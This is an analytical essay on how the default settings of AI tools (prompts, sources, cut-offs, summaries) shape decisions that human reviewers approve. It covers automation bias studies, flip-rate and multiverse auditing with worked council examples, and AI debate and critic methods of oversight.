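With no investigation, she acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for a share *q* of innocent defendants. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone is guilty after such a result is

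0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*q* ≤ 0.3, or *q* ≤ 3/7. The prosecutor therefore chooses *q* = 3/7. For 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge convicts all 60 people in the first column, although she knows that only 30 defendants are guilty. When the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, she has no preference and is assumed to convict. If *q* were slightly lower, she would prefer to convict. No design can produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 people are.

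The investigation doesn't improve her verdicts either. She gets 70 out of 100 right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. If she were stricter and convicted only when she was at least 90% certain, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions (30 divided by 0.9), about three of them of innocent people.

Some uses of AI tools fit this model well. A vendor or manager usually fixes the settings before a case arrives, as the prosecutor does, and the tool then reports what those settings produce. The designer may also prefer one answer. DOGE's staff were looking for grants to cancel, and an insurer pays less when its doctors sign denials.

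Many designers have no such aim. The vendor whose tool removes duplicates, for example, gains nothing if the bus lane fails. But the judge's arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's motive. If the prosecutor had picked the same tests because they were cheap, the judge would still convict 60 people. Motive is needed only to explain why the prosecutor chose exactly 3/7. A designer without that motive could end up with any value of *q*, and small differences can matter a great deal. At *q* = 1/2, a result that points to guilt leaves the probability of guilt at 46%, so the judge acquits everyone.

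The model overestimates real reviewers, who seldom know the design as the judge does. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation cleared every innocent person, she would convict on any bad result, and the prosecutor could win convictions in far more than 60% of cases. The model also doesn't let the prosecutor hide a result after he gets it, whereas an officer can rerun a prompt until she likes the page and delete the other versions. But the model underestimates reviewers in one way, because the judge can't consult other sources and a real reviewer often can.

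### How far people follow a recommendation

Even a reviewer with all the relevant information may not use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to the report, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

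Hiring provides a large recent test. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations, which produced 1,526 usable decisions. Each time, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the five were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The AI recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could control how biased they were. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates:

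| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| Only the white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed milder bias just as closely. For high-status jobs, an AI set to match the bias of real language models favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants who saw its recommendations did so 75% of the time. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced less, but they were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

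The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so accepting the AI's suggestion was a reasonable way to break a tie. A recruiter who examines any one decision will find nothing wrong with it, and the bias appears only across many decisions. The experiment therefore shows how a value-laden default can survive review, but it can't show that people would pass over a strong candidate for a weak one.

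Doctors can follow a tool's wrong suggestions even when the question has a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These suggestions were simulated too, and in a real clinic doctors might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans.

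Following AI advice can also be the right policy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. A hospital that simply told doctors to distrust the tool would avoid the harm from wrong advice but also lose the benefit of correct advice.

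### When people read the summary instead of the original

A summary can affect a decision without recommending anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who read AI summaries of product reviews would make different choices from people who read the reviews themselves. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, seventy people took part, and those who read a summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the original.

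That gap of 32 percentage points probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers picked summaries that had drastically changed the tone of a review, for example from negative to positive. Only about 26% of the summaries they tested changed the tone at all. The experiment does show that when a summary changes the tone, readers may act on the changed version.

People who see both texts are better protected, though the order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products that a friend wanted, such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading each of two more texts, an AI summary and four customer reviews. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to create positive and negative versions, so the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

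The statistical model in *First Impressions* implies that a summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. When the two disagreed, the reviews could overturn an opinion formed from the summary, but the reverse was rare. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful even where the summary had moved them more, so asking people whether a summary influenced them is a poor check.

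A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summary moved attitudes towards the side it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to support for policies or to what people intended to do.

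An official who must justify a decision may read more carefully than the participants in these experiments, who were shoppers and web users with nothing at stake. But the official may never see the original, and then nothing can displace the first impression.

### Citations that few people open

Designers often respond to this problem by linking each statement to its source. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that does this for AI legislation. The 24 participants, all aged 18 to 24, explored two unfamiliar bills as if they had to explain them to a community organisation. One bill covered automated hiring tools and the other covered health chatbots. Participants read each bill alone for three minutes, then questioned the AI about it for nine. Every answer included citations that opened the relevant passage, and the researchers had shown participants how to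 open one.

Participants trusted the citations but rarely used them to check an answer. One praised them as a way to "cross-verify the sources" but admitted not having checked any. Another assumed the system was drawing on the text correctly. Some did find the citations useful for navigating a bill.

The system also suggested follow-up questions. One participant followed a suggestion about the chatbot bill's 60-day rule on keeping data, noticed that the bill didn't require deletion afterwards, and later proposed clarifying this point. The suggestion was useful, but readers have limited time, and pursuing suggested questions leaves them less time for others. The system could have influenced which issues participants judged, even though they regarded their final judgments as their own. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised such influence as a mild form of agenda power.

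The study had no comparison group without citations or suggested questions, so it can't measure how strong either effect was. Participants were unpaid volunteers with no decision to make, and one said they would choose their questions more deliberately if they had a real say.

### Too little time or authority

Skipping the check can make sense for a reviewer. Suppose a summary omits something decisive in one case out of 25, and comparing it with the original takes 20 minutes. An official who checks every case needs more than eight hours, on average, to find each omission. If she checks only her first 20 cases, there is a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) that she finds nothing wrong, and she may then conclude that checking is a waste of time. Claimants would probably want her to keep checking, but they don't set her targets. The Home Office's tool saves time on transcripts, but officials can use that time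 for checks only if managers don't fill it with more cases.

Small amounts of extra work can discourage corrections. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect, which suggests that employers can't easily make up for an awkward form by paying people to be careful. A department creates the same imbalance when it lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written justification for every disagreement.

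A reviewer who notices the problem may still lack the power to fix it, like the agency chair whose objections DOGE overruled. More commonly, a reviewer can reject the result but can't change the earlier choice that shaped it. A recruiter may reject any of the 100 applicants who passed the filter but can't lower the cut-off. A councillor may vote down the scheme, but she can't rerun the tool with the emails included, and a vote is a poor way to find out what they contained.

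### When reviewers do catch errors

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and similar studies that did find bias reported much weaker effects. This is a good reason not to apply the hiring figures directly to experienced recruiters. But professionals can still show the bias, since the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were reading mammograms, which is their job.

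Experience also helps reviewers resist automation bias. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of showing this bias were less than a tenth as high for those with more training, though the sample is too small to trust the exact figure. *Bias in the Loop* found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and that sceptics caught more errors. A team could use these findings when assigning reviews.

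Recording a judgment before seeing the tool's output is another promising safeguard. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample before receiving AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The harmful switches were about 7% of all assessments, but they would be a larger share of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change the rate of harmful switches, but it made the resulting errors larger.

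The order may matter less when the advice is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Explanations don't always help people review an AI's answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors who had received a biased answer about a rare blood disease did no better after they saw the model's reasoning. A likely reason is that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easy compared with doing the task alone, as research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found. A persuasive paragraph of reasoning may give the reader nothing to check. Readers also left the citations in *AI-Voyager* unopened, although they were one click away, so Gaikwad and colleagues recommend displaying the cited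 passage beside each claim and asking readers to confirm important provisions before they draft anything. The researchers have not yet tested either idea.

All these safeguards work best on things the tool shows the reviewer. A passage beside a claim helps someone check that claim, but no claim on the councillor's page concerns disabled access. She also can't usefully record a judgment first if she has read nothing to base it on.

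Before opening the page, she could read a random 50 of the 3,300 comments that the tool counted, note what worried her, and check whether the page covered it. A sample of that size would have an 89% chance of including at least one comment about disabled access. The tool could also list the topics it had dropped, with the number of comments on each. This would add only a line or two, and *x* and *x*′ would no longer produce the same page. The list would still miss the shopkeepers' worry about lost trade, because the tool never made it a topic. Finding that gap takes a reader with different topics in mind, such as a traders' association. In proposals for debate between AIs, a second model fills this role by raising objections.

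None of this helps much unless the reviewer can act on what she finds. The councillor needs to be able to send the page back, have an officer upload the emails or lower the cut-off, and postpone the vote until she has read the new version.

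## How to test what a default decides

Reading a random sample of comments helps the councillor with one scheme. The council can also test the tool itself by changing a setting, rerunning the tool on the same records and counting how many decisions change.

The method comes from psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) re-examined a study of 275 women that had linked religiosity to fertility and relationship status. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether a woman who was dating one partner counted as single, and which uncertain answers to exclude. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. Steegen et al. listed reasonable alternatives for each choice and ran the analysis under all 120 consistent combinations.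 The link was statistically significant in seven of them, about as many as expected by chance.

This is called a multiverse analysis, because one set of questionnaires can produce many reasonable data sets. It can also show which choice affects the results most. In a second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result, and the results depended a lot on how the researchers classified women who were dating. A clearer survey question would have removed the ambiguity about these women's relationship status.

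### Six steps and their costs

In an invented example, a council uses an AI tool to summarise applications for hardship grants. An officer reads each summary and uses a checklist to approve or refuse the grant. An auditor tests the tool on 200 past applications.

The auditor starts by listing the choice points, such as the prompt, the sources, any cut-off and the length of the summary. Undefined terms are easy to miss. Human coders sorting news reports would ask whether a labour strike counts as a protest, but a model can produce plausible labels without the question coming up, as *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out. The list should also include the model. When models from seven providers scored the same texts, 65.6% of the variation in scores was related to the models and 34.4% to differences between the texts, according to *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026).

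Next, the auditor writes at least one alternative for each choice. Each alternative must be one an informed person would defend, or a changed decision proves little. Automated audits can get this wrong. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), experts reviewed ten research findings that an AI audit had flagged. In nine cases, the audit had not shown that a defensible alternative would lead to a consequential change.

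The auditor then reruns the tool with each combination of settings, and officers decide the cases again. Two very different summaries can lead to the same decision, so comparing the summaries alone, for instance with the coverage score from the Canadian audit or a measure of balance between sources, would take less work but would not be enough. Officers should not see the same application twice, because they may remember it. With eight versions of the tool, eight officers can each decide all 200 cases once, reading 25 summaries from each version.

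The last two steps are to read a random sample of what the tool removed, and to ask the people affected whether the alternatives were the right ones. With some rough assumptions about time and prices, the costs look like this:

| Step | Main cost |
|---|---|
| List the choice points | Two days for someone who can see every setting |
| Write alternatives | Half a day with people who disagree about the default |
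| Rerun the tool | £80 for 1,600 summaries at 5p each |
| Compare final decisions | 267 hours of officers' time, at ten minutes per decision |
| Read what the tool removed | 12.5 hours for 150 files, at five minutes each |
| Ask affected people | Several weeks to recruit applicants and hold a few meetings |

Computing costs less than any other part of the test. An outsider may be unable to complete the first step, because a vendor or department can refuse to disclose its prompt.

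The number of runs needed also grows quickly with the number of choices. Three choices with two options each need eight runs, and ten such choices need 1,024. One multiverse analysis in political science contains 3.6 billion combinations, according to *IPMAN* (2026). A small pilot can show which choices deserve a full test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated the savings for a safety test in which AI models grade other models' answers. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5%.

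### Eight runs on the same 200 cases

In the notation used earlier, *T* is the tool, *T*′ is the tool with one choice changed, and *d* is the way the officer decides. For *N* cases, the flip rate is

*F* = (number of cases where *d*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *d*(*T*′(*x*))) / *N*

The auditor tests two definitions of hardship ("income below a set line" and "unable to pay for essentials"), two source lists (the application form alone, or the form plus the council's rent and tax records), and summaries of 100 or 300 words. The eight runs lead officers to approve these numbers of grants:

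| Definition | Sources | 100 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Form only | 80 | 84 |
| Low income | Form and records | 90 | 94 |
| Unable to pay for essentials | Form only | 116 | 130 |
| Unable to pay for essentials | Form and records | 114 | 128 |

The auditor has to compare the runs case by case, because totals can hide changed decisions. Under the essentials definition with 100-word summaries, adding the council's records reduces approvals only from 116 to 114. But if 12 applicants lost their grants because the records showed savings, and 10 others gained grants because the records showed rent arrears, then 22 decisions, or 11%, would have changed.

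For each choice, four pairs of runs differ in that choice and nothing else:

| Choice changed | Decisions changed in the four pairs | Average | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 36, 46, 24, 34 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Source list | 10, 10, 22, 22 | 16 | 8.0% |
| Summary length | 4, 4, 14, 14 | 9 | 4.5% |

The source list changes 10 decisions under the low-income definition and 22 under the other. Suppose the council currently uses the low-income definition, the form alone and short summaries. An auditor who changed one setting at a time from there would need only four runs, half as many as testing every combination, but would never see the source list's larger effect under the other definition.

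An average also doesn't show how many people could get a different decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses two measures to compare prediction models that are almost equally accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people whose result changes under at least one alternative model, and discrepancy is the largest share whose result changes when a single alternative replaces the current model. If 60 of the 200 applicants get a different decision in at least one of the eight runs, ambiguity is 30%. If switching from the current settings to any one alternative changes at most 50 decisions, discrepancy is 25%. In a real dataset for predicting arrests, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. In a related dataset on violent crime, 72.9% of African Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people, so there is good reason to break flips down by group.

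### Separating a choice from chance

Some of those 35 changed decisions might have changed anyway. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero doesn't remove all variation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that even at the most deterministic setting, repeated runs of the same question differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

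The auditor therefore runs each of the eight versions twice, with different officers deciding the repeats, which doubles the cost. Results can vary between runs even when the settings are identical, and Illingworth measured this kind of variation by running one asylum prompt a hundred times. Suppose that, on average, the two runs of a version lead to different decisions in 6 of the 200 cases, so the repeat rate *r* is 3%.

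Let *f* be the share of decisions that the choice itself changes. Two runs with different settings will disagree if the choice matters and chance doesn't cancel its effect, or if the choice doesn't matter and chance creates a difference. If every case is equally prone to chance,

*F* = *f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*r*, which gives *f* = (*F* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*)

After correcting for chance, the definition's effect falls from 17.5% to 15.4%, the source list's from 8% to 5.3%, and summary length's from 4.5% to 1.6%. The figure for summary length is based on nine changes in 200 cases, and chance alone produces six, so the difference is too small to rely on. The correction is also approximate, because chance mostly affects borderline cases.

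A 3% rate of different decisions on identical pages is plausible only because the officers follow a checklist. If they used their own judgment, the rate might be 15%, and the auditor would need many more applications to detect the effect of the source list.

Repeating one prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not how the prompt affects them, as *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) explains. The paper also warns that a model update can look like noise. An auditor who tested one definition in March and the other in May could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the definition, so it is better to alternate between the definitions or use the same model version throughout.

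Rewording a definition without changing its meaning provides another baseline, because competing definitions also differ in wording and a model may react to that. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. They then reworded some of the definitions without changing the rules. Depending on the concept and model, changing the definition altered 2.9% to 61.0% of labels on average, and rewording altered 1.4% to 22.2%. Changing the definition always had the larger effect, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0.

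The 61.0% comes from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news and needs careful interpretation, because the texts were single-sentence claims without the facts about a news outlet that some definitions require. Under five of the six prompts, Sonnet gave at least 98.8% of the texts the same label, so much of the apparent sensitivity comes from nearly all the texts switching from one label to another. An auditor who gets a very high flip rate should check whether the records contain the information each definition requires.

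Low variation between identical runs can also mislead, because the answers may still depend on the prompt's wording or be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a table of gene measurements, running each prompt ten times. Each model's answers to the same prompt barely varied between runs. But when one prompt for a top-20 list stressed statistical significance and another stressed the size of the effect, Gemini's two lists shared only about three genes. GPT-5.2's shared about 17, and Claude's were identical. In a separate check, Claude consistently named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

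### Reading a sample of what the tool removed

Rerunning a tool with alternative defaults reveals only the removals that at least one alternative would reverse. If every version of a hiring filter penalises gaps in employment, no rerun will bring back the applicants rejected for those gaps, so someone has to read rejected files to find them.

If a share *p* of the rejected files should have passed, a file picked at random has a chance of 1 − *p* of being a correct rejection. The chance that all *n* files in a random sample are correct rejections is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one mistake is therefore

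1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of rejections are wrong and the auditor reads 150 files, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Rearranging the formula gives the sample needed for a 95% chance at other error rates, which is roughly 3 divided by *p*:

| Share wrongly removed | Files to read | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 12 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 hours |

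An auditor who finds no mistakes in 150 files can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. But the rate could still be 1.5%, which would be 13 or 14 of the 900 applicants rejected in the earlier hiring example, or 750 out of 50,000.

A sample with no wrong rejections doesn't rule out errors that affect a particular group. Suppose 45 of the 900 rejected applicants have gaps in employment, and the filter wrongly rejected nine of them. Those nine are 20% of the group but only 1% of all rejections, and a sample of 150 would miss all of them about one time in five. An auditor who suspects a problem with one group should sample that group separately.

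The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every mistake. A reader who spots only 70% of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%. Readers who know the tool rejected a file may defer to it, so the auditor should mix in accepted files and hide the scores. Even then, a reader who applies the tool's definition of a suitable applicant will tend to confirm its choices.

If the sample does contain mistakes, it gives only a rough estimate of the total. In the hiring example, 40 of the 900 rejected applicants were suitable, so a sample of 150 should contain six or seven. Finding seven would suggest about 42 in total, though the true number could plausibly be from 20 to 80.

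### When the choice of model or prompt reverses a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran tests like these on a large scale in social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, they used 18 models, with several prompts per task, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published work. One task was to label sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from reference labels, most of them assigned by people.

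An honest researcher who picks one reasonable setup would reach the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. Someone willing to try every model and prompt could find a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion that results from such choices "LLM hacking", whether deliberate or accidental. They recommend choosing the setups in advance and reporting every one tested.

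These percentages are not flip rates, because Baumann and colleagues counted errors against accepted answers, after excluding texts on which the human labellers disagreed. There is no accepted answer about which of the two definitions of hardship is correct. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. But false positives were most common when the reference labels gave a result close to the significance threshold, and an auditor should likewise expect most flips among borderline applications.

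In the same study, the style and detail of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. In Messing's safety test, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. These results fit those of Mamaev and colleagues reasonably well, because rewording a question usually matters less than changing its meaning.

Wording can still matter, depending on the model and the task. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful type of rewording lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 percentage points on average and GPT-5's by 5.7, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Typing errors and misplaced spaces lowered scores more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the differences may be chance.

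Faghih and colleagues did separate the two. At a higher temperature, different wordings of a question disagreed more often than repeats of one wording in 11 of 12 comparisons. For one small model on a test of common misconceptions, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats. But *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would deal with first in various situations and found no statistically reliable shift after rewording 262 prompts. A council can't assume that either result applies to its own tool.

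### Choices inside the audit

The auditor decides which alternatives to test, and can get a low flip rate by choosing ones that barely differ. Steegen et al. call their method "inherently subjective" and set no threshold for a robust result. AI doesn't remove the problem, since AI analysts in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reached different conclusions from the same data, and explicitly encouraging them to search for a particular result could steer them substantially. An auditor should therefore publish the prompts and write down the alternatives before seeing any results.

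The auditor can check the list by asking the people affected. Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) let the public help choose between design options for a model through a citizen science platform. The survey in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) explained that comparable models can disagree, checked that participants had understood, and then offered five or six ways to settle a disagreement, with the drawbacks of each. The council could show applicants both definitions of hardship and some of the cases whose result changed. Applicants might propose a third definition, such as being in debt to a lender. Testing it would take four more runs and another 133 hours of officers' time, not counting any repeats.

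Using a model in place of the officers would reduce that expense, but automated graders have defaults of their own. In Messing's safety test, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and graders' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Individual graders can also be inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly, its verdicts flipped between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the question. It is safer to use graders to pick out cases where the versions seem to lead to different decisions, and have officers decide those along with a random sample of the rest.

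A choice can be illegitimate even if its flip rate is low. If both definitions of hardship exclude people who are paid in cash and can't document their income, switching between them would change nothing for those applicants. A low rate can also affect many people, since 1% of 70,000 decisions is 700. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, a better prompt might have changed few decisions, but the cancellations would still have been unlawful.

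The council can use the flip rate to judge how much depends on a default, and therefore how carefully someone should justify it. A high rate doesn't show that the default is wrong, as removing suspected bots from the vaping consultation illustrates.

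## How oversight methods from alignment research can cover upstream choices

A test can show the council that its definition of hardship matters more than the length of its summaries, but it can't alert an officer during a case that the tool has just settled a contestable question. Methods from research on scalable oversight might provide such alerts, though researchers have mostly tested them on questions with known answers.

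In a typical experiment, researchers fix the question, the possible answers and the standard of correctness in advance, then measure how often the judge picks the right answer. Many upstream choices don't fit that design. "Did 140 people mention disabled access?" has a right answer, but "Should a topic that 4% of people raised reach the councillor?" and "What counts as DEI?" don't.

Suppose two AIs debate whether the bus-lane page fairly summarises residents' main concerns about the design. The AI defending the page could win without making a false statement. The page would still leave out residents who want no bus lane, because the officer asked only about design. To cover that choice, the council would need the AIs to debate the officer's prompt itself.

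It would also need a different measure of success, such as how often the councillor votes the way she would have if she had read the whole record. The recent experiments with human judges measured accuracy instead, so their results apply only in part.

### What a second AI adds to one adviser

In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. An asylum official with one AI summary is in that position too. In an earlier experiment with human judges, many of the errors under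 consultancy arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether factual claims were true, before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. Participants could question the AIs in both formats.

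In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. They had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a narrower question, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

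| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, tested on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with weighted voting by several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

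Debate beat the single adviser in both experiments. The adviser did the most damage when it argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one. Rahman and colleagues ran 140 such sessions, and only 49% of judges still had the right answer at the end.

The gains from debate are modest, though. In the newer experiment, four in ten judges still chose the wrong answer out of two after a debate. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

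Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is less promising. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A council that automated both the debate and the judging therefore could not rely on debate to improve accuracy.

When a committee of AI judges of the same kind discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave way more often if they were right than if they were wrong. The pattern reversed when the committee was diverse.

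All these questions had right answers, whereas *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and AI judges, and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role. A debate about a value-laden choice may therefore end with the judge keeping their original opinion. This is a problem if the judge is the officer who wrote the prompt, but less of a problem if the judge is an elected councillor, since voters chose her partly for her opinions.

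### When rivals reveal everything

An older argument in economics resembles the case for debate. In the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge, the prosecutor designed an investigation that led to 60 convictions, although only 30 defendants were guilty. A defence lawyer who could order a full test of those 60 people would clear the 30 who were innocent.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates a general result of this kind that Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1986. The result assumes that informants may withhold facts, but that the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. If, whatever the truth is, at least one informant wants it known, then the decision-maker learns the whole truth.

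The debate over the bus lane's design fails that last condition. An AI arguing for a kerbside lane and one arguing for a central lane both lose nothing by ignoring residents who want neither. If the council instead had one AI argue for the scheme and one against, the second would have an incentive to report those residents' views and the 270 comments on disabled access. Whoever assigns the sides therefore determines which omissions a debater has an incentive to expose.

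Competition can even reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if the chance of it working well is above 50%. Each firm can either publish results that tell every patient whether its own drug will work well, or publish nothing. These are the shares of patients who buy from firm 1 and firm 2:

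| | Firm 2 publishes nothing | Firm 2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Firm 1 sells more by publishing nothing, whether firm 2 publishes (40% against 34%) or not (25% against 20%). The same is true for firm 2, so neither publishes, although both would sell more if both did. A firm that publishes alone loses to its rival the patients for whom its drug works badly. If each firm could also publish results about the other's drug, each would want to, and patients could learn everything.

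Both AI debaters should therefore be able to search the entire record and use anything in it, including evidence about the other side's case. If each can use only the documents that support its own side, the debate resembles the market in which neither firm publishes. In the bus-lane example, they would also need the emails and letters that the officer never uploaded.

The economists also assume that the decision-maker can take in all information without effort, so neither side can drown out the other. A councillor reading between two meetings can't do that, and a debater could bury one awkward fact under twenty trivial ones. Word limits help, but they make each debater choose what to leave out.

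*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the AIs jointly reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In the bus-lane case, they could agree that 270 of the 4,400 distinct comments concern disabled access. The councillor would still have to decide whether 6% is enough to matter, which no further checking can answer. Separating the count from that judgment would be useful even if the AIs never resolved the latter.

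### Critics that look for omissions

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output. To find that the councillor's page omits disabled access, the critic needs the comments as well as the page. It also needs an instruction such as "List concerns in the comments that the page leaves out, with the number of people who raised each."

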